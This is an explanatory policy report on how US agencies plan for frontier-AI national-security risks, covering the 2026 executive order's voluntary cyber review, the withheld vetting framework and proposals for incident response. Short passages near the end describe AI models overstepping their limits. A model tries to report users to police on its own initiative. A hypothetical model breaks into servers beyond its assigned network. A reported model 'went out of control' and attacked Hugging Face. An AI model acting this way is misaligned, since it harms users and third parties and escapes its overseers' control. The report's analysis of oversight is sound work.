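# US federal national-security planning for frontier AI: what mitigation plans could cover and who would lead them

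## What the White House asked Congress for, and the agencies involved

On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress prepare the national-security agencies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments worry about them because many of their skills can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair a hospital's network or help an intruder break into it.

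The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) says in one sentence that Congress should make sure "the appropriate agencies within the national security enterprise" have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do and what that means for national security. The same sentence calls for plans "to mitigate potential concerns", informed by consultation with the models' developers. The White House did not specify the concerns, the agencies or the powers.

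Trump ordered his staff in December 2025 to write a national AI framework, and they produced more than two dozen recommendations in seven parts, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The recommendation on frontier models is oddly placed in the part about American communities. It follows items on household electricity bills, permits for power generation at data centres, and scams aimed at older people, and is followed by grants for small businesses. When the White House later summed up the framework in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it listed children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but did not mention national security.

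Where the frontier-model request appears is a poor guide to its importance, since Trump signed both an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI and security within eleven weeks. However, the White House did not say what result it wanted on frontier models, whereas its neighbouring request on electricity set a goal that anyone can check, that data centres should not raise household bills.

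### What the sentence asks for

The White House needs Congress most for technical capacity. An agency can write a plan on the president's order, but it needs money appropriated by Congress to hire model testers, buy computing power or build a secure laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, which relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

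Agencies are then to use this capacity to understand the models' capabilities and "any associated national security considerations", which require different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of flaw in industrial control software. The developer is usually best placed to run the tests that establish this. Judging whether it matters for national security requires knowing which water plants run the software and which foreign intelligence services are trying to get into them. Much of that information is classified, and the developer may never see it.

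It is unclear who would write the plans, because the White House's wording allows three readings, which would produce quite different laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) read the request as asking that agencies have enough technical capacity to mitigate the concerns. Congress could then comply by funding that capacity in the budget, without anyone writing a plan. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote that Congress itself may establish the plans after consulting industry. In the most natural reading, which lies between these two, agencies write the plans and Congress makes sure that they do, presumably through a statute with a deadline.

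The White House named only one method, consultation with developers. This makes sense because the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, but a request for consultation does not oblige a company to answer or to hand over a model, and it does not include anyone else. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House discussed its framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August 2026, and had no plans to publish the text. Researchers, state officials and most infrastructure operators therefore cannot check what the companies and the government agreed.

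*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the whole document as "nonbinding legislative recommendations", so Congress can adopt, rewrite or ignore them. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

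Two other recommendations in the framework narrow who could carry out a plan. The White House told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead. It also wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, partly because, it said, development has national-security implications. If Congress followed this advice, the job would fall to existing federal agencies. The wording would still allow Congress to give one of those agencies new powers over developers, or to set up an office that tests models but makes no rules.

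### What a plan has to contain

In this report, a mitigation plan is a government plan that specifies the event that triggers action, the agency responsible, the action it takes, and the legal power under which it acts. A document that lacks any of these may be a good study of a problem, but officials will have to improvise the missing part during an emergency.

The National Contingency Plan, the federal plan for oil spills and releases of hazardous substances, has all four. For oil, a sheen on the water can be enough to trigger the plan, and whoever is in charge of the ship or facility must report it at once to a national hotline. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible inland and the Coast Guard on the coast, each through a coordinator it has designated in advance. The coordinator oversees containment and cleanup, and can take over if the polluter does the work badly. The Clean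 Water Act grants this power.

An AI counterpart would have to be about as definite. It might provide that if a test shows a model can carry out a particular kind of attack, a named agency must warn the operators of the systems at risk within a day and, under a named statute, require the developer to hold back the release. The trigger is harder to write than it is for oil, because anybody can see a sheen, while a model's abilities may show up only in tests that need expert staff and the developer's permission. Capacity and consultation therefore belong in the same sentence as plans, because without them the government may not find out that the triggering event has happened.

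The March sentence contains none of the four parts. "Potential concerns" doesn't specify a trigger, "appropriate agencies" doesn't identify any agency, and "mitigate" could mean anything from a phone call to a ban.

### The agencies

The White House had been more specific eight months earlier. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the public database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), assigned the gathering and sharing of intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, a testing centre in the Commerce Department and two White House offices. "National security enterprise" is a looser term, which Trump defined only in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That memorandum replaced one that President Biden had signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in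 *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. NSPM-11 defines the enterprise as the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025), the intelligence agencies, and others that run national-security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role", a phrase that could cover every body described below.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the computer systems that carry classified and military information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal systems and assists operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies.

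Three of the bodies belong to the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards, which companies mostly follow by choice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The third body, the Bureau of Industry and Security, regulates exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, and can refuse a licence or penalise a company that ships without one.

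The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear weapons and owns 17 national laboratories, which have scientists cleared to work on weapons secrets and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It also has the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which Trump launched in November 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Treasury manages the government's finances and works with banks on the security of the financial system. Under Executive Order 14409, it also leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

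Two officials coordinate the work of others. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and, since October 2026, has chaired a White House task force on AI, whose creation Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which elsewhere means AI far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026) covered the change in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the government, with a small White House office and no operational agency. The two officials jointly run the task force's working group on the safety pledge that AI companies signed in September, according to Stan (2026) in *Super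 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Most of these bodies test, advise, gather intelligence or defend the government's own systems. Only the export-control bureau routinely tells private companies what they may not do, and its power covers only exports and other transfers to foreigners. Legal power therefore looks like the hardest part of a plan to supply. But the administration has compelled a developer at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

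### Federal steps since October 2023

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2024 | Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25 on AI | Crowell & Moring |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
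| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | AGORA |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | White House |
| December 2025 | Trump orders his staff to write a national AI policy framework | SiliconANGLE |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes the National Policy Framework | SiliconANGLE |
| May 2026 | The Department of War announces agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks | White House |
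| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give CAISI early access to new models | Washington Examiner |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security | Federal Register |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft AI bill becomes public | Roll Call |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces National Security Memorandum 25 | Congressional Research Service |
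| By 9 July 2026 | The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model | Congressional Research Service |
| 4 August 2026 | The White House reviews its model-vetting framework with AI companies | Forlini |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge | Mascellino |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Ruberry |
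| 15 October 2026 | The task force adopts its charter and begins a 120-day period of work, which runs into February 2027 | Stan |

### Three views of what should come next

There are three main views on how to settle what the White House left unspecified. The administration favours voluntary testing, in which developers let agencies examine new models before release, mainly for their ability to hack. A second view is that the government should first build its own expertise and write emergency plans, so that it can respond to whatever danger arises. A third is that Congress should impose binding requirements on developers.

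The three camps disagree partly about which dangers to plan for. Preparing for cyberattacks and codebreaking requires different people and powers from preparing for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model, or a model that acts outside the limits its developer set. The camps also disagree about which agency should lead and whether companies will keep cooperating voluntarily once doing so delays a release.

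## The case for voluntary testing centred on cyber capability

The administration plans to give defenders a head start. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, led to Executive Order 14409 two months later. Such a model is as useful for repair as for attack, so it matters who gets it first. The administration therefore wants developers to voluntarily give access to their strongest models to the government first, then to companies that run or protect important systems, and finally to the public.

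Trump gave his reasons at the start of the order, which was published in the Federal Register. He wrote that the United States leads the world in AI because its industry has the talent and because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He granted that advanced AI raises national-security problems that agencies have to deal with together, but he wanted them to do so by working with companies, so that the best and most secure technology goes into use quickly. On this view, putting models into use quickly improves security, presumably because foreign rivals will have similar models before long, and a government that spends a year licensing the American ones leaves its own networks undefended in the meantime.

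The case for focusing on hacking is stronger than the order's opening lines suggest. Testers can give a model a copy of a company's network and see whether it breaks in. The test hurts nobody, its result is hard to dispute, and the NSA employs people who break into foreign networks. Testers cannot run an equivalent test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because they cannot try out the weapon. Early warning is also more useful against hackers than against most other threats. Engineers can often repair software within weeks of learning about a flaw, but a month's warning about a new pathogen is not enough time to produce a vaccine.

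A voluntary scheme also needed no new law. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the administration could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would have immediately blocked an attempt. If that is right, the alternative to voluntary testing in June 2026 was to wait for Congress.

Companies also benefit from voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security, but warns that they may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

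### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump almost signed a stricter order in May, but the administration withdrew it when technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. Trump thought it too regulatory. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and the order he signed on 2 June cut that to 30, the legal publisher Mondaq reported. Industry had pushed for 14 days. The leaked draft and the final order were otherwise nearly the same.

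The length of the review matters to both developers and testers. Under a 90-day review, a developer that releases a new model every three months would always have a finished model waiting for release. A 30-day review makes the wait tolerable but leaves testers a third of the time, and people discover some abilities only after working with a model for a while. The Congressional Research Service lists, as one of the order's possible gaps, that the review may be too short to find the risks.

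### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) until 1 August 2026 to build the scheme. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.

The scheme begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The agencies also set a threshold, and a model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term any other way, so people without a security clearance cannot find out exactly what it means. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

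The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA, and others in the Department of War. The phrase "such a determination" could mean deciding where the threshold lies or deciding that a particular model has passed it. Most readers take the Director to be in charge of both.

A developer can then do three things, all of them optional:

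- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) gives the same interpretation, with a narrower release to partners coming before any broad one. Trump set no length for the partners' stage, so the total delay formally has no upper limit. There is also no minimum, since "up to 30 days" would allow a developer to offer the government a week.

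Finally, under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. For weeks, people in Washington had been discussing an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, clause 3(c) ruled out that idea.

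However, the clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence. It does not limit their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. The clause would also be hard for a developer to enforce, because the order includes a standard disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable in court. A company that thought officials had turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing requirement would have to sue on some other ground.

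### One model from first inquiry to release

Suppose a company called Larkfield is training a model called Heron. In January, its testers notice that the partly trained Heron can break into practice networks that the company's previous model could not. Larkfield decides to ask the government whether Heron is covered.

Heron's developer could also have chosen not to tell the government. The order does not require a developer that declines to take part to notify anyone, does not penalize it, and does not give officials the power to inspect its model. Officials might not learn of Heron's abilities until it goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service puts refusal by major developers first in its list of gaps. Even a willing company has to work out whom to contact, because the order puts three departments in charge and does not designate an office to take inquiries.

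Suppose the NSA runs its benchmark of 40 practice networks, with a threshold of 25, and Heron breaks into 31. The Director therefore designates Heron a covered frontier model. But the result applies only to the version the NSA tested in January. Larkfield trains Heron for two more months, then connects it to software that lets it use hacking tools and divide a job among many copies of itself. The order has no rule about testing it again.

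The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this problem in May, before Trump signed the order, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). The group pointed out that a system's abilities come from the combination of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power behind it. It therefore advised the government to choose developers for review instead of individual models, but the order selects models. Under the group's proposal, Larkfield would come under review as a company, along with each later version of Heron.

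Now suppose Heron is mediocre at hacking, with a score of 10, but gives a chemist expert help in making a nerve agent. Its score is below the threshold, so it is not a covered frontier model, and Larkfield can release it immediately and still comply with the scheme. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might find the problem if Larkfield has a separate agreement with it. Section 3 does not mention CAISI and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

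On 1 April, Larkfield gives the government 30 days of access to the Heron that scored 31. The order does not settle whether "access" means an account on Larkfield's servers or a copy of the model, which would be far more useful to the testers but far more dangerous to lose. The Congressional Research Service notes that sensitive details about models may attract attackers as they accumulate in federal systems.

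On the twentieth day, the testers discover that Heron can take over a controller that hundreds of water utilities use. The order contains almost no measures for mitigating this risk. It sets no deadline for anyone to warn the utilities. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws can help coordinate a repair, but no rule requires Larkfield to delay Heron's release until the utilities have installed it. Officials can ask Larkfield to hold Heron back, but if the company refuses, section 3 gives them no further step, and they must find a power in another law. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would apply to a criminal who had already attacked a water plant with Heron, but not to the company that released it.

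If Larkfield agrees to wait for the repair, it might then propose 60 of its customers as trusted partners, and officials might want to remove nine and add a dozen small utilities. The order provides only that the two sides "collaborate". It sets no selection criteria, no maximum number of partners, no way to settle disagreements and no appeal for excluded companies.

The partners receive Heron on 1 May. The order has no rule about when everyone else may have it, or who decides. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how this works in practice, although it came before the agencies had finished the scheme. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, though officials had no formal power under the order to require this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration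 had approved a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, and Forlini dates the public debut to 9 July, 13 days after the partners received the model.

Of the four parts of a mitigation plan, section 3 is clearest on the trigger and the responsible agency. The trigger is a definite threshold, though few people can see it, and the responsible official is the NSA Director. The order does not specify what the government should do about a dangerous model or under what legal power.

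### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to fill in such details, and they finished on time. An official confirmed in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has withheld the text from the public, so outsiders have only the accounts of people who attended its meetings with companies or heard about them.

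Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the document, gives the fullest version, based on reporting by Axios. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and the developer would have to restrict its employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, would conduct the review.

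The restriction on employees goes well beyond the order, under which a developer only has to give the government access. It is a sensible precaution against theft or misuse by insiders, but it also makes participation more burdensome, because the company's engineers could do much less with their best model for up to a month. If a voluntary scheme requires too much, companies will start to doubt whether they should take part.

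It is unclear whether the framework is still limited to hacking. The version Axios reported covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define the capabilities or the risk. A model that helps make nerve agents would seem to qualify. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites people who described a policy for vetting cybersecurity risks. If Axios's wording is accurate and officials apply it broadly, the administration has quietly extended the framework beyond the order's own trigger. If not, the second version of Heron still falls outside the framework.

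According to both accounts, the framework exempts open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and change it. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, and that some of the leading developers are in China, where an American voluntary review would have little influence. The exemption therefore does little harm for now. It is still an odd gap, because a review of an open model can change the outcome only before release. A company can withdraw a dangerous closed model from its servers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

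### The fight over publication

The White House had not published the framework by early November 2026, despite repeated demands. An unnamed official told Axios in August that the text was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects mainly that officials now help decide which companies can release their products and which customers get them first, and that no one outside the executive branch can see how.

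A week later, 28 groups that seldom agree, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, signed an open letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions of the framework, but wanted it to release the standards, requirements and procedures. On competition, they argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers cannot prepare for them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left such developers out of its discussions.

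The suit seemed to be getting somewhere in September, when the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. The administration then declined to produce them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October came with an index of what it was holding back, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. There are 30 records, 60 pages in all, and the government withheld every page:

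| Record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

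The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves a lot to case-by-case judgement. The 28 messages show that officials were already clearing partners for early access by late June, five weeks before the framework was final. The government explained that it draws these partners from confidential customer lists it receives from the companies. This is a reasonable way to start quickly, but it favours organisations that already buy from a frontier developer. Trump's order singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for help, but few of them are likely to be on such a list.

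There are strong reasons to keep some of this material secret. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA worries about, and might include unpatched flaws. It would also let a developer train a model to score just under the threshold. Publishing the names of trusted partners would tell thieves which companies hold an unreleased hacking tool.

These arguments do not apply to the procedure. An enemy learns little from knowing which office takes inquiries, how long each stage lasts, what a partner must do to qualify or how a company can object. Protect Democracy observes that the order requires only the benchmark to be classified. The government now argues that releasing the records could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and relies on an exemption meant for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the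 official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Some details in the seven pages may deserve protection, but the government also maintains that it cannot separate out any passage it could release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government is right.

Secrecy also creates a practical problem for allies. In October it was still unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). This matters to allies because a European bank that runs the same software as an American one has the same flaws to repair.

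### The case for doing less

Some opponents of regulation thought that Trump should not have signed the June order either. In their view, he had given way to the people in his administration who worry most about AI safety and got only a shorter review in return. Their main objection was that once the government had a benchmark, a threshold and an official who rules on each model, Congress or a later president would need to add very little to turn the voluntary review into a licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made much the same observation, but approvingly, saying that the order lays a stronger foundation for a workable mandatory system than Biden's 2023 order did.

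These critics also dislike the classified benchmark. Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers whose work has to meet the standard cannot read it.

The order could have given the federal government a smaller role and still kept much of its content. The government would defend its own networks, help operators repair software and prosecute people who hack with AI. Developers would test their models and decide for themselves when to release them. This would avoid the risk that officials favour one company over another.

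The summer's events give some support to the critics' prediction. Within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing power, a leading developer held back a model at the government's request and waited for permission to launch it. Mondaq had already suggested that the review might be almost mandatory in practice, because a company that refused could expect scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

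The weakness of the smaller role is that it leaves the government out of deciding who gets a head start. Each developer would pick its own early users, most likely from among its best customers, and no one would be responsible for a water utility that buys from none of them. Developers also lack the NSA's knowledge of which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter. Anyone who thinks a model like Mythos is a serious danger to infrastructure should probably want the government involved in that choice, though leaving it out is reasonable for those who expect defenders to get good tools soon enough anyway.

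### Outside assessors and public criteria

Others accept the scheme's aims but want someone to check the NSA's work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency's Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert is in a position to notice. A test that is too easy would cover harmless models and delay them for weeks, while one built around last year's attacks could miss a model that has found a new kind of attack.

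Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are nonprofit institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Liu models the arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines the service and government officials make the decision. Cleared agencies would likewise make the final decisions on AI models.

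This would probably catch technical errors. Liu concedes that another layer of review takes time and money, and the time matters more because the limit is 30 days. The assessors could save some time by examining the benchmark before any model arrives. A harder problem is that the centers Liu has in mind work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. They are independent of Larkfield, but less independent of the official whose judgement they would be checking. An assessor that suspected the NSA of going easy on a favoured company would have to report that suspicion to its main customer.

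Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The criteria might admit operators of large water systems and companies that maintain widely used software. A utility could then see whether it qualifies and, if not, what it has to fix. The government could still keep the names of the chosen partners secret.

Public criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But under the present arrangement, a party or company that officials denied access would have no published rule to cite, and might never learn that its rival had access.

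Of Liu's two proposals, the criteria seem the better choice, because NIST could write them without changing the benchmark or lengthening any review. Neither proposal would let assessors examine a model that its developer has not submitted.

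## The case for building government expertise and emergency plans first

Some analysts think the government first needs staff who understand the models and a rehearsed way to respond when one causes harm. It has little of either, and they argue it will need both whether Congress settles on voluntary testing or binding rules. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, gives the fullest account of this view. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in November 2025. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, is a shorter playbook written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in May 2026, when the White House was still deciding how to respond to the Mythos model.

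### A public problem in private hands

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for national security, but most of the people who understand the models are employees of the companies that build them. Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, and the internet grew out of a Pentagon research programme, so officials knew about both before almost anyone else. With AI, they depend heavily on what developers tell them.

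Egan and colleagues doubt that developers will keep disclosing enough. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists when testers encouraged it to take initiative. The company drew criticism, although later tests found that several rival models sometimes did the same. Another developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might expose it to liability and regulation. These are anecdotes, but companies have a clear incentive not to look for dangers and report them, because doing so makes them seem more dangerous than companies that don't look.

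Safety also costs the developer money, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The think tank IFP made this argument about security in 2025, warning that a firm spending enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind its competitors.

Egan and colleagues also argue that preparation protects the industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which killed nobody, and the far worse one at Chernobyl in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since American utilities had already cut their reactor orders sharply before 1979, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. Still, a government that can judge an accident's severity is less likely to overreact to a small one.

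### The three capacities

The CNAS report divides the work into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

Situational awareness means learning what new models can do early enough to prepare. Many preparations, such as expanding defences against disease, have little to do with AI and take a long time. Tests of the best American models give useful warning because cheaper, foreign and open models have usually gained the same abilities soon afterwards. Egan and colleagues would therefore make CAISI the government's technical centre for AI risk and increase its budget about sixfold. They would also have Congress protect employees who report dangers at AI companies, because existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct and do little to protect an engineer who reports a lawful release they think is dangerous. They want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting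 and testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

Policy agility means being able to change the rules quickly. A federal regulation typically takes two or three years. In the 180 days the White House took to produce its AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues propose a permanent group of agencies under the National Security Council and the White House science office. They cite the Cyber Response Group, created in 2016, which meets regularly instead of waiting for a crisis. The new group would report to Congress every quarter and write "policy playbooks" that list the government's legal powers and the officials to alert in each scenario.

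These playbooks come closest to the plans that the White House requested in March 2026. Many of the powers they would list already exist. By declaring a national emergency, the president can activate more than 130 statutory powers, and an agency can skip the usual public comment on a new rule if it has good cause. An official with a list of the relevant powers can start using them on the first day of a crisis. But someone has to keep the list current. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years. A draft update from late 2024 was still not final in November 2025.

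Incident response means containing the damage and then finding out what went wrong. For the investigation, Egan and colleagues want an AI Security Review Board, modeled on a board that began investigating major cyberattacks in 2022. That board examined how Chinese hackers got into US officials' Microsoft email accounts in 2023. Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the cause, and the board found a series of avoidable errors. But its members worked part time and completed only three major investigations. When it investigated Chinese intrusions into telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information, and it had no power to compel them. The administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members, subpoena power, and liability protection for companies that cooperate.

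### The playbook written after Mythos

Rosen and Covino also want a larger CAISI, closer contact between agencies and developers, and better preparation for emergencies, and they agree that planning for hacking alone is too narrow. But they wrote after Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do to software, and they put more weight on immediate defence. CISA and the NSA would use AI to attack federal networks to find their weaknesses, while the Energy Department's laboratories would work with infrastructure operators on the systems that run physical equipment. The playbook also covers protecting model weights.

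Rosen and Covino want the Director of National Intelligence's office to combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies, whereas Egan and colleagues would have CAISI lead on AI risk. Rosen and Covino also want the director's office to develop warning indicators, each tied to a response officials have chosen in advance, such as tighter export controls. Tying warnings to responses is more definite than listing available powers because it commits the government to act when a warning comes.

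Rosen and Covino also point out that the testing agreements seem to cover only models that a company intends to release. Developers usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so CAISI may never see the most capable ones. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate access to these models through voluntary agreements, while Egan and colleagues at least want a plan for compulsion.

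### What an AI incident plan would contain

Neither document includes a finished incident plan, but a scenario with Larkfield's imaginary model Heron can show what one would need. Suppose Heron is now on sale. On a Saturday night, a Larkfield engineer notices that copies of Heron running a security test for a customer have broken into another company's servers.

Larkfield has to decide whether this counts as an incident. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before release, and that any event that weakens a claim in it count as an incident. If Larkfield had claimed that Heron stays inside the network its user chooses, the break-in would count even if it did no damage. The definition therefore covers near misses. But the developer writes the claims, so unless someone reviews them, it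 could keep events from counting as incidents by claiming very little.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, published the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* in 2026. It covers events in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes or could cause harm. That includes the break-in, but perhaps not an attack by a criminal who uses Heron exactly as its designers intended. Egan and colleagues would count that attack too, along with attacks on AI systems themselves.

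Larkfield also needs to know whom to tell, and by when. Under the incident regime, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this kind of formal notification from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. A company can take part in that exchange without having any duty to report an incident when it happens.

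The problem became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Two months later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House framework for reviewing models had no public standard for reporting incidents. Companies had no formal reporting process of their own either, and state laws on incident reporting did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

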